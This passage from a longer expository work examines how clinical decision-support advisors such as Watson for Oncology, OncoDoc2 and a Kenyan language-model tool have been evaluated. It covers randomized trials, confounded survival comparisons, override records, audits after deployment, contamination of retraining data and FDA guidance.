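Ricci-Cabello, Carvallo-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers’ compliance*, found eleven studies of OncoDoc or OncoDoc2 published by May 2021. They classed two as before-and-after studies without a control group, nine as case studies, and none as a randomized trial.

A guideline-based advisor can also make decisions worse if doctors use it carelessly. In a study that Klarenbeek and colleagues discuss, boards followed the guideline in 94.2 percent of decisions when they had answered OncoDoc2's questions correctly, 80.0 percent when they had made a mistake in answering, and 90.2 percent when they had not used the system. Boards may have skipped it for easy patients, so the last figure is not a fair baseline. Doctors did resist some of the wrong output. Of the 394 decisions that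 Lefranc, Cojean-Zelek and colleagues examined at three hospitals, 86.8 percent followed the guideline but only 75.4 percent followed what the system had displayed, so in at least 45 cases the board followed the guideline against the system's advice.

None of the 35 studies that Ricci-Cabello and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes, so the review cannot show whether any of this helped patients. The reviewers cite their own earlier meta-analysis, in which breast cancer patients whose care followed guidelines died at 67 percent of the rate of other patients. Following the guidelines may explain part of that difference, since guidelines rest largely on trials. But doctors also depart from guidelines when a patient is too frail for the standard treatment, and frail patients die sooner whatever treatment they receive.

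### Counting what happens to patients

A trial at Duke University shows that a program can improve outcomes for cancer patients. Researchers trained a model on 8,134 past courses of radiotherapy to predict which patients would need emergency care or hospital admission during treatment. From January to June 2019, they ran it every week on patients starting radiotherapy and randomized those with a predicted risk of 10 percent or more. One group saw a clinician once a week, as usual, and the other had a second mandatory visit each week.

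The extra visits reduced the rate of acute care from 22.3 to 12.3 percent, or about one fewer case for every ten courses of treatment (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022, *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*). Staff completed 444 of the 557 extra visits, and a typical visit took five minutes of a clinician's time.

The SHIELD-RT trial is weak evidence for an advisor like Watson. Its model was trained on outcomes, specifically which earlier patients had needed acute care, and did not imitate experts or choose cancer treatments. Both groups also consisted of patients the model had flagged, so the trial tests the effect of the extra visits. It cannot show whether the model identifies high-risk patients better than their doctors would.

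A larger trial, outside oncology, tested advice itself at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients there. Penda's AI Consult is a language model that reads the electronic record during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should review the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an earlier study of 39,849 visits, in which independent physicians rated the quality of care and clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

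Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used a nearly identical tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomized 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

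| Endpoint | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use | | | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with the AI. Treatment plans clearly improved, but treatment failure did not differ significantly.

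In the last row, the unadjusted percentages slightly favor the control group, but the adjusted ratio favors the AI. This is probably because the clinics contributed different shares of the patients in each group. One clinic accounted for 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the controls, and another for 2 percent and 13 percent. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the unadjusted percentages are misleading, and the analysis has to adjust for clinic. On the adjusted estimate, the AI could have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

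Better plans could fail to produce better results for several reasons. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The experts rated the plans by reading notes, which a language model is good at improving, but the trial found no clear change in antibiotic prescribing. Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, an expert panel rated 92 percent of the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases and partly in another 57.3 percent.

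The trial may have been too small. Treatment failed in fewer patients than the researchers had expected, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### The missing trial in oncology

No randomized trial appears to have tested whether a cancer treatment advisor, trained on experts or otherwise, improves patients' outcomes. Macheka and colleagues looked for prospective studies of AI in cancer care after diagnosis, published from 2013 to May 2023. They found 15 and counted seven as randomized trials, none of which involved a treatment advisor. The trials tested tools such as a voice-based exercise coach, a program that predicts how long an operation will take, and a prompt for doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients. The closest to a treatment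 advisor was software for planning brachytherapy, which places radioactive sources in the prostate, but doctors had already decided to use brachytherapy. The reviewers classified SHIELD-RT as observational although it was a randomized trial, but it did not test a treatment advisor either.

Klarenbeek and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2019 and reached a similar conclusion. The nine studies of oncology decision support they reviewed, with 7,985 patients, showed better workflow and closer adherence to guidelines but no significant difference in clinical outcomes. Only two of the nine tried to improve a clinical outcome directly, and both measured pain. All nine had a serious or critical risk of bias.

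Language models have not changed this so far. Konzmann and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and found mostly retrospective comparisons with tumor boards. One of the few prospective studies gave cases to 21 sarcoma centers, but it too measured whether the models agreed with expert consensus.

Even large experiments still do not test what happens to patients. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote 2,250 treatment strategies for difficult lung cancer cases, working unaided, with a reference search tool, or with an AI advisor that used the same knowledge base. Experts from 15 institutions had listed in advance what a good strategy should contain, and the physicians' scores out of 100 averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with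 the advisor.

The search group makes this a better experiment than most, because more than half of the advisor's apparent benefit also appeared when physicians could only look things up. A trial that compared an advisor only with unaided doctors would attribute the whole benefit to the advice. But the score measures how fully a written strategy meets the experts' requirements, so it reflects any mistakes in those requirements. Wang and colleagues call for prospective studies of the effect on patient care.

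### Why survival comparisons mislead

As a shortcut, a hospital with old records and access to the advisor can enter past patients' records into the system, divide the patients by whether their treatment matched the advice, and compare how long they lived. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this with 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China, in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. The 128 patients whose treatment matched, meaning Watson marked it green or orange, survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the other 107.

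Nobody in the study followed Watson's advice, because the tumor board had chosen the treatments before physicians entered the cases. The advice therefore can't have caused that difference, which is as large as the effects of the best interventions in stomach cancer. The comparison can only show that patients whose treatment happened to match Watson's advice did better, and there are good reasons to expect this even if the advice were useless.

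Suppose a study follows 1,000 patients, 800 of them fit and 200 frail. After two years, 80 percent of the fit patients and 40 percent of the frail ones are alive, whichever of two treatments they receive. The advisor recommends the harsher treatment for everyone, but doctors give it to only 700 of the fit patients and 50 of the frail ones. The rest receive the gentler treatment. Survival is 77 percent among patients treated as advised and 56 percent among the others, even though the treatments are equally effective. The gap arises because patients who cannot tolerate the advised treatment are counted in the second group and lower its survival rate.

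In Qingdao, the recorded differences point to the extent of the cancer more than to frailty. Among the discordant patients, 52.3 percent had the most extensive spread to lymph nodes, compared with 37.5 percent of the concordant ones, and distant metastases were also more common. The discordant patients scored no worse on the usual scale of daily functioning, and somewhat fewer were over 70. Money may also have mattered. Tian and colleagues say that many Chinese patients could not afford the targeted drugs Watson recommended. Such patients may also have had less access to other care.

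Adjusting for stage, tumor type and HER2 status moved the hazard ratio for death only from 0.312 to 0.374. (The abstract reports the unadjusted figure as the adjusted one.) Even after adjustment, concordant patients died at little more than a third of the rate of discordant patients. The adjustment did not include earlier treatment, or lymph node spread as a separate factor. Leaving out earlier treatment matters for the six discordant patients who received apatinib, a drug with evidence as a third-line treatment, because people reach third-line treatment only after other drugs have failed.

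The reasons for discordance are the best evidence that Watson's advice did not produce the gap. Fifty-five of the 107 discordant patients received SOX, a combination that includes S-1, which was missing from Watson's options. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which SOX was about as safe and effective as the alternative. If these 55 patients died at the same rate as the concordant group, the remaining 52 must have died at more than four times that rate to produce the reported ratio. A difference in treatment is very unlikely to have so large an effect. Much more plausibly, the discordant patients were sicker in ways the model didn't capture.

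Language model researchers have begun to use the same shortcut. In a preprint that Konzmann and colleagues single out for its more advanced methods, Schmidl and colleagues compared survival among patients grouped by treatments that a model or a tumor board had selected. They used Kaplan–Meier curves, which plot the share of patients still alive over time, and Cox models, which estimate hazard ratios and can adjust for recorded differences. Neither method can adjust for what the records omit, such as a doctor's impression that a patient would not get through six rounds of chemotherapy.

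### The parachute argument

Andrew Norden, a former IBM Watson Health executive, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling Watson for Oncology. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked in the investigation that Scientific American reprinted. Nobody runs such a trial because the benefit is obvious, and Norden thought the benefit of giving doctors the best information was obvious too. He also noted that many accepted medical practices have no randomized trial behind them.

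He was right about that last point, but a lack of trials elsewhere isn't enough to justify the parachute comparison. We know that people who jump from a plane without a parachute almost always die, that a parachute almost always saves them, and that the result is clear within minutes. A cancer patient without Watson still had an oncologist and often a tumor board. Watson's advice changed 5 percent of decisions in China and 13.6 percent at Manipal in India, and for most of those changes it would take years to learn whether the patient had benefited.

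Norden's argument also depends on Watson having supplied the best information, which a trial would have tested. In his own slides from July 2017, he had criticized some of its advice as unsafe.

The comparison works best for a hospital like UB Songdo in Mongolia, where the alternative to Watson was a generalist and the benefit could therefore have been large. But a small trial can detect a large benefit. If an advisor cut deaths from 30 to 5 percent, about 33 patients in each group would probably be enough to show it. Treatments with modest effects need big trials, and intuition about them is unreliable.

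Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on AI in medicine, gave commercial reasons for the missing trial: regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one, hospitals were already buying, and a marginal result would have been "really bad news" for IBM. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought a company should have to prove such a system safe and effective before using it on patients. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gachon University Gil Medical Center, saw no reason to wait, since AI would spread through medicine anyway. Even if Lee was right about the spread, hospitals would still need to know which advisors to adopt.

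### Randomizing only the cases that differ

A trial of an advisor can be much smaller than the Kenyan experience suggests if it concentrates on patients whose treatment the advice could change. When the advisor and the local doctors recommend the same thing, the patient gets the same treatment in either group, and so adds random variation to the trial but almost no information about the advice. SHIELD-RT avoided this problem by randomizing only flagged patients, since the others would have kept their usual weekly visit either way.

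The number of patients a trial needs in each group is approximately:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients who have the event, such as a relapse within two years, without the advice, and p₂ is the share who have it with the advice. The constant 7.85 is chosen so that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

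Suppose the advice differs from local care for 20 percent of patients, and following it lowers their risk from 30 to 25 percent. Everyone else has a 30 percent risk either way. Across all patients, the risk falls only from 30 to 29 percent. The effect is a fifth as large, and because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial that enrolls all patients must be about 26 times as big as one that enrolls only those for whom the advice differs.

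| Who enters the trial | Doctors follow the differing advice | Change in risk | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | Always | 30% to 29% | 32,600 |
| All patients | Half the time | 30% to 29.5% | 131,000 |
| Discordant cases only | Always | 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| Discordant cases only | Half the time | 30% to 27.5% | 5,100 |

These figures assume that researchers randomize individual patients and keep track of all of them. They also assume that the advisor affects patients only through the choice of treatment. If the advisor's agreement made doctors overconfident and less watchful, patients whose doctors agreed with it would suffer, and a trial that excluded those patients would miss the harm.

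The smaller trial must screen many more patients than it enrolls. To find 2,500 discordant cases, the hospitals must record a decision and run the advisor for 12,500 patients. If reviewers exclude two in five of the discordant cases and half of the remaining patients decline to take part, that number rises to about 41,700. But screening takes minutes of staff time per patient, while following someone for years is expensive, and the trial would follow only 2,500 people instead of 65,200.

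Randomization is ethical only where there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A trial should not randomize whether a lung cancer patient with active tuberculosis gets immediate chemotherapy, for example. Independent specialists, preferably from several hospitals, would review each case where the doctors and the advisor disagree, and exclude those where good evidence or clear safety concerns favor one side. The remaining cases would mostly involve contested decisions or inherited local practice, where nobody knows which approach serves patients better. Patients must also know about the disagreement and agree to have their treatment chosen at random.

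Researchers can randomize either the treatment or the advice. If they randomize the treatment, half of the patients get what the advisor recommends and half get what the board chose, which tests whose choice is better. If they randomize the advice, the board reconsiders half of the cases after seeing the advice, which it is free to reject. This is closer to real use, but it needs more patients because boards will reject some of the advice. It also risks contamination, since a board that has learned the advisor's preferences may apply them to patients in the other group. Randomizing whole boards prevents this but has the drawback that OncoDoc2's planners faced.

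A trial that measures survival takes years, and the advisor may change before the results arrive. Investigators would have to either keep the advisor fixed while medical practice changes or test a mixture of versions.

A trial that reports only an average effect can also miss benefits and harms that cancel out. If the advisor is right in half of its disagreements and equally wrong in the other half, the trial will find no effect, even though each disagreement affected the outcome. Researchers should therefore record the disputed treatments in each case and name the most common disputes in advance. When one dispute dominates, as the one over SOX did in Qingdao, an ordinary trial comparing the two treatments would be more useful, and its result would still apply after the advisor was no longer sold.

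## Override records and audits after deployment

Most hospitals that use an advisor will never run a trial of it, but all of them can study what their doctors did with its advice. An override is a recorded decision by a doctor not to follow a recommendation. Overrides take almost no extra effort to collect because doctors produce them as they work. But they are hard to interpret, and they leave out bad advice that doctors accepted. A hospital needs a post-deployment audit to find that bad advice. This is a planned check of the advice and its effects once the advisor is in routine use.

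### What an override can mean

Suppose a doctor in South Korea rejects the treatment Watson for Oncology recommends for a patient with stomach cancer. Watson may have given poor advice. National insurance may not cover the drug, or the patient may not want it. The doctor may be used to prescribing something else, or may have stopped reading the recommendations because so many earlier ones were useless, a problem known as alert fatigue. The hospital should respond differently to each of these, but it can't tell them apart if the log records only "not followed".

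| Reason for the override | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Poor advice | Report it to the developer and look for similar cases |
| Local constraint, such as a drug that insurance does not cover | Add the constraint to the advisor |
| Patient's wish | Record it, and leave the advice alone |
| Doctor's habit | Compare the evidence for the two treatments |
| Alert fatigue | Show fewer and more relevant recommendations |

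A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because doctors who reject 2 percent of the advice may have an excellent advisor or may be deferring to a mediocre one.

### Overrides of medication alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with medication alerts, which warn a doctor, for example, that an ordered dose looks too high or that the patient's kidneys may not tolerate the drug. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than imitating experts, but researchers who study them must also decide whether the doctor was right to override the computer.

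*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text on the order screen and required no response, so doctors never gave reasons for overriding them. The researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode and sampled 382 cases. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

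| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The reviewers approved of 353 of the 382 responses, or 92.4 percent. But 354 of the alerts were irrelevant, so a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would presumably have been right 92.7 percent of the time. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered.

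The computer log also undercounted overrides. It listed 182 of the 382 cases as not overridden because the doctor had changed or deleted the order. But doctors often re-entered the same order within 48 hours. When the reviewers included those cases, they counted 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were actually overrides. An evaluator of a treatment advisor should therefore compare the recommendation with the treatment the patient received, not with the button the doctor clicked.

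Before the reviewers discussed their differences, they had limited agreement, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate.

Other alerts have had very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs and kidney function.

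| Alerts | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently overridden alerts, Seoul | 93% | 340 of 355 (96%) |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 85 of 289 (29%) |

The studies sampled overrides differently, and the primary care study covered only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between 96 and 29 percent is too large to ignore. Doctors overrode most alerts in all three settings, and in one of them they were usually wrong to do so.

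The kidney study also shows why fatigue is hard to prove. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, compared with an average of 70 percent among the rest. Seeing so many alerts may have worn them down. They may also have treated more patients with poor kidney function and known which alerts they could safely ignore, although the reviewers judged the heaviest overriders' decisions appropriate slightly less often than other prescribers'.

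### Departures from a cancer center's pathways

Oncology pathways are a closer parallel to Watson. A pathway is a set of treatment recommendations for each type and stage of cancer, usually narrower than a guideline. UPMC, a Pittsburgh-based hospital network, writes its own. Gebhardt, Heron and Beriwal (2017), in *A peer review process as part of the implementation of clinical pathways*, explain that UPMC bases its radiotherapy pathways on national guidelines, published studies and its own experience. Doctors throughout the network enter each treatment decision into an online tool. If they depart from the pathway, a director responsible for that type of cancer reviews the choice, typically within two days.

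In 2015, doctors at 22 sites entered 6,965 decisions, of which 605 (8.7 percent) departed from the pathway. The directors rejected fewer than 1 percent of these. UPMC (2016) listed the reasons:

| Reason for departing from the pathway | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| Patient too ill for aggressive treatment | 53.2% |
| Patient doing well and wanted more aggressive treatment | 17.1% |
| Patient refused the standard treatment | 13.8% |
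| Cost to the patient | 1.0% |
| Physician disagreed for some other reason | 14.9% |

The last row amounts to about 90 decisions, or 1.3 percent of the total. The number may be this small because the pathways were so good that doctors hardly ever disagreed with them, or because some doctors who preferred another treatment followed the pathway to avoid a review, which only departures triggered. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that awareness of the review encourages compliance. The directors reviewed only the 605 departures, so nobody knows how many of the other 6,360 decisions should also have been departures. The directors also worked for the institution that wrote the pathways, which makes them poor judges of whether a pathway reflects inherited local practice.

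Staff at Roswell Park Comprehensive Cancer Center, which uses commercial pathways, reviewed 2,997 decisions made over a year and found that 84 percent followed the pathway, according to the center's *Decisions to Stray From Clinical Oncology Pathways Are Often Justified* (2020). Doctors departed from it more often for metastatic cancer (22 percent) than for treatment given before or after surgery (13 percent). AJMC's *Study Finds Almost All Deviations From Clinical Pathways Were Justified* (2020) reports that only 1 percent of the departures were unjustified, which would be about five decisions.

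Some of Roswell Park's doctors departed from the pathway because they knew of a new drug, or a new use for one, that the pathway did not yet include. These overrides are the most useful to an auditor because they show that the advisor is out of date, but they are easy to mislabel. At City of Hope, a cancer center in California, off-pathway choices were typically due to new data, but the system logged them under disagreement with the pathway or in a free-text comment (*Integrating Academic and Community Cancer Care and Research through Multidisciplinary Oncology Pathways*). A menu of override reasons should therefore include "newer evidence".

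When doctors at Roswell Park depart from a treatment pathway, they must choose a reason from a menu and also type one. A team led by a senior nurse checks the typed reason against the medical record and refers unclear cases to the oncologist. Some apparent departures are mistakes in using the software. HMP Global Learning Network's *Clinical Pathways Roswell Park Comprehensive Cancer Center* reports that 3 to 5 percent of the time, doctors pick an off-pathway option for a treatment that was on the pathway.

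Many pathway programs aim for 80 to 85 percent compliance. Stephen Edge, who led the Roswell Park study, said that "any rate that one chooses is arbitrary", because nobody has validated these targets. A target also makes the rate less informative. *Early Findings on the Use of Clinical Pathways* (Jackman, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston aimed for 70 to 85 percent and sent its oncologists monthly figures. The researchers sorted the oncologists into five groups by compliance in the first 90 days, when the groups' medians ranged from 50 to 100 percent. Over the next nine months, all five medians moved into the target range.

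Jackman and colleagues conclude that practice became more uniform. Some of the change would have happened anyway, because groups chosen for extreme results tend to move back toward the average. Doctors who know the target can also meet it without choosing better treatments. Edge's team warned that paying doctors for compliance could make care worse.

### When the choice affects a real patient

Chris McIntosh, Leigh Conroy and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested whether doctors judge a machine's work differently when it will be used to treat a patient. Their program designs radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. It learned one hospital's practice from the plans of 99 patients already treated there. For each new patient, it finds the most similar earlier patients and infers a plan from theirs.

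The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2021. UHN, the network that runs the hospital, describes the test in its announcement *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it?* (2021). For each of 100 patients, the treating oncologist compared the program's plan with one that a radiation therapist had made in the usual way, without knowing which was which. Half of the patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. The other half were about to begin and would receive the plan their oncologist chose.

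| | Machine plans |
|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable, all patients | 89% |
| Chosen over the human plan, all patients | 72% |
| Chosen, patients already treated | 83% |
| Chosen, patients about to begin treatment | 61% |

The program also cut the time needed to prepare a plan from 118 hours to 47.

Distrust of computers cannot easily explain the drop from 83 to 61 percent, because the oncologists did not know which plan came from the computer. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, said in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that when the two plans were of similar quality, doctors seemed to go back to plans like the ones they had used before, which would be habit. But doctors may also examine a plan more carefully when a patient is about to receive it, and some may have found faults that they would have overlooked in an exercise. We cannot tell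 which group of doctors chose better without outcomes for patients treated under each kind of plan. Chance may also have contributed, since with about 50 choices in each group, the true drop could be anywhere from 5 to 39 points.

The study also shows that experts sometimes reject recommendations they consider acceptable. The oncologists passed over 28 percent of the machine plans but judged only 11 percent unacceptable. They therefore chose the human version over an acceptable machine plan in at least 17 percent of cases. A hospital that counted every rejection as a machine error would have more than doubled the apparent error rate.

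McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that licenses the technology, but the drop in acceptance they reported was unlikely to help sales. After the study, the hospital began using machine plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. A hospital that tests an advisor on old cases should expect its doctors to accept less of the advice when they are treating current patients.

### Sampling the accepted advice

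None of the pathway programs reported whether the decisions that followed the advice were good. An audit can estimate this from a fairly small sample.

Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations and doctors override 100 of them. The hospital asks specialists from other institutions to review all 100, along with 90 chosen at random from the 900 that doctors accepted. The reviewers see the patient's record and the recommendation, but not whether the doctor followed it. These are the invented results:

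| | Recommendations | Reviewed | Poor advice found | Estimated poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 69 | 150 |

The reviewers found poor advice in 9 of the 90 accepted cases, or 10 percent, which implies about 90 among all 900. The overrides therefore caught this share of the poor advice:

share caught = 60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40 percent

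Doctors followed the other 60 percent. If the hospital had reviewed only the overrides, it would have found that its doctors were usually right to reject advice and might have concluded that their supervision was working.

The advisor's estimated error rate is 150 in 1,000, or 15 percent. Dividing the 69 poor recommendations by the 190 reviewed gives 36 percent, which overstates the rate because the review included every override but only a tenth of the accepted cases.

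The estimate rests on only nine cases, so the true number of poor recommendations among the 900 could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 160. The overrides may therefore have caught between 27 and 55 percent of the poor advice. Reviewing 360 accepted cases would roughly halve that range. At ten minutes each, the extra 270 reviews would take a specialist 45 hours.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which auditors review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the earlier verdict. They also recommend sampling high-risk cases separately. For a cancer advisor, these might be patients over 80 or those on third-line treatment. The hospital should report the high-risk results separately, because combining them with the rest would make the advice look worse than it is for the average patient.

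The reviewers should be able to mark a recommendation as defensible, so that contested cases do not count as poor advice. They will still miss any mistake they share with the advisor. The audit should also count outcomes that appear quickly, such as severe side effects or emergency admissions.

### How advice contaminates later data

Hospitals and developers often want to reuse doctors' decisions to test the advisor or train its next version. This works badly if the doctors saw the advice before they decided.

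In the example, doctors followed 900 of the 1,000 recommendations. If the hospital treats their final decisions as the reference standard, the advisor scores 90 percent, although the outside reviewers' findings imply that only 85 percent of its advice was sound. This method counts about 90 poor recommendations as correct because doctors followed them, and 40 sound ones as wrong because doctors did not, so the errors partly cancel out.

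Retraining on the same decisions is worse. Those 90 poor recommendations would enter the training data as correct answers, and the next version would be more likely to repeat them. If the hospital then tested that version on decisions made with the advisor's help, the score could rise even though the advice had not improved.

Models that learn from outcomes can also be misled when care prompted by their predictions changes those outcomes. In SHIELD-RT, the Duke radiotherapy trial, extra visits kept some of the flagged patients out of the hospital. Retraining the model on those patients would teach it that they had never been at high risk. Data from the control group, whose visits followed the usual schedule, would not have this bias.

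A hospital can collect some decisions that the advisor hasn't influenced by withholding the advice in a random sample, perhaps one case in ten. The advisor still runs and stores its recommendation, but the doctor decides without seeing it. If doctors choose the recommended treatment for 75 percent of these patients, and for 90 percent of patients whose doctors saw the advice, then the advice is changing about 15 decisions in every 100. Reviewers can compare the quality of decisions in the two groups, and developers can test the next version on the cases decided without advice.

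Some patients would miss out on good advice if the hospital withheld it. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by delaying the advice until the doctor has recorded a decision. The doctor can then reconsider, and the hospital keeps both answers. Warnings of immediate danger, such as a drug that could cause fatal bleeding, should always appear at once.

The software should choose at random which cases to withhold advice from, because staff would probably withhold it where they thought it mattered least. Even then, the decisions will not be entirely free of the advisor's influence, because doctors who have used it for years know what it tends to recommend and may choose the same treatment out of habit. The hospital should therefore also keep a set of decisions from before installation, although these will gradually go out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a sealed test set stops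 being independent once developers use its results to guide their revisions.

### The internal review of Watson for Oncology

An audit should also examine how the developer built the advisor. IBM examined some of this for Watson for Oncology in 2017 but did not publish its findings. Andrew Norden presented the criticisms in internal slides that STAT later obtained.

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* summarizes the slides and the replies. The slides included criticism of the small number of invented training cases, and examples of advice that conflicted with national guidelines and reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, even though the drug carried the strongest type of safety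 warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. According to the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favorable results.

The slides included complaints from customers. A doctor at the hospital in Jupiter, Florida, told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from testing and had not gone to real patients. It said the episode showed the importance of testing, and that Watson was meant to supplement doctors' judgment. IBM replied that it had improved the system in response to feedback, with 11 software releases over the previous year.

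The hospital may well be right about the bleeding patient, and testing is meant to find such errors. But in its reply, the hospital did not address the complaint from Jupiter, which had been using Watson for its own patients, or the criticism of the training cases. The two partners also contradicted each other. The hospital said that IBM had replaced real patients with synthetic cases, while IBM, according to STAT, still claimed to have trained the system on real ones.

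A buyer could not have settled that question from public statements. An auditor should ask the developer for training records that show who answered each case, where they worked, when they answered, whether the patient was real, and what happened when the experts disagreed. If the training cases were invented, the auditor should test the advisor on consecutive local patients, because real records have gaps and contradictions that invented cases may lack.

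### Versions, updates and local data

Watson had eleven releases in a year, about one every five weeks, so a study that enrolled patients for six months could have tested five or six versions. One published evaluation used version 17.1 and another used 18.9, but many studies did not report a version, and IBM's website gave no version history. When two hospitals found different concordance, readers could not tell whether the doctors or the software caused the difference.

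The problem is harder with language models, because a vendor can change the underlying model without changing the product's name. Abou Mrad and colleagues count any such change as a new version. They would also keep the model's instructions fixed. An audit of three programs that write clinical notes used an AI system to check the notes. Changing only that system's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A hospital should therefore store the version, the instructions and the patient data behind every recommendation.

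Rerunning a fixed set of test patients after each release, as Keikes and colleagues proposed for Watson, will reveal changes in the advice. Abou Mrad and colleagues would add regular review of new cases, because a fixed set can't detect changes in the hospital's patients. They also want hospitals to decide in advance which results would make them go back to the previous version.

An advisor's recommendations can also become outdated as medical practice changes. An auditor can measure the delay by recording when a guideline changed and when the advice changed. If 20 patients a month have the cancer covered by the guideline and the update takes three months, 60 patients will have received outdated advice. A sudden run of overrides in which clinicians cite the same new drug may be the first sign that the advice is out of date.

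Errors can also enter through the patient data. Hong and colleagues describe how much work it took to supply the SHIELD-RT model with correct information. During development, they could look up completed courses of radiotherapy. In the clinic, they had to identify patients who had just started, and the scheduling software was little help. It used the label "final treatment" both for the last session of a long course and for the only session of a single-session course. Some draft prescriptions were part of the planned treatment, but others were for doses the doctors no longer intended to give.

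Staff had to check these by hand. Extracting the data took a physics resident about five hours a week, and running the model and sending alerts took the lead investigator another hour and a half. Later in the study, two investigators independently reran the model to verify its output. Patients still missed some of the extra visits. The team thought this was mostly because staff overlooked an alert or the patient forgot. An audit that checked only the model's predictions would not have found these missed visits.

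Hong and colleagues warn that automation bias and changes in the patient population could become problems if the system were used beyond the trial's six months, so it would need regular checks.

All these results should be reported by site. Suppose two hospitals each receive 500 recommendations, of which 75 are poor. Specialists at the first hospital override 95 recommendations, including 57 of the poor ones. Generalists at the second override 5, including 3 of the poor ones. Together, as in the earlier example, they make 100 overrides and catch 40 percent of the poor recommendations. But the first hospital catches 76 percent and the second only 4 percent, so patients at the second are in much more danger than the average suggests.

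### What regulators require

In the United States, an advisor may not need the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at all. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which programs qualify. The agency published it on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

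- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last of its four conditions, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used. Under that standard, Watson's users should have learned that a few New York doctors had supplied the answers to invented cases. The agency also accounts for automation bias, including errors of omission, and considers this bias more likely when a decision is urgent. But none of the four conditions requires an audit after release or evidence that patients do better.

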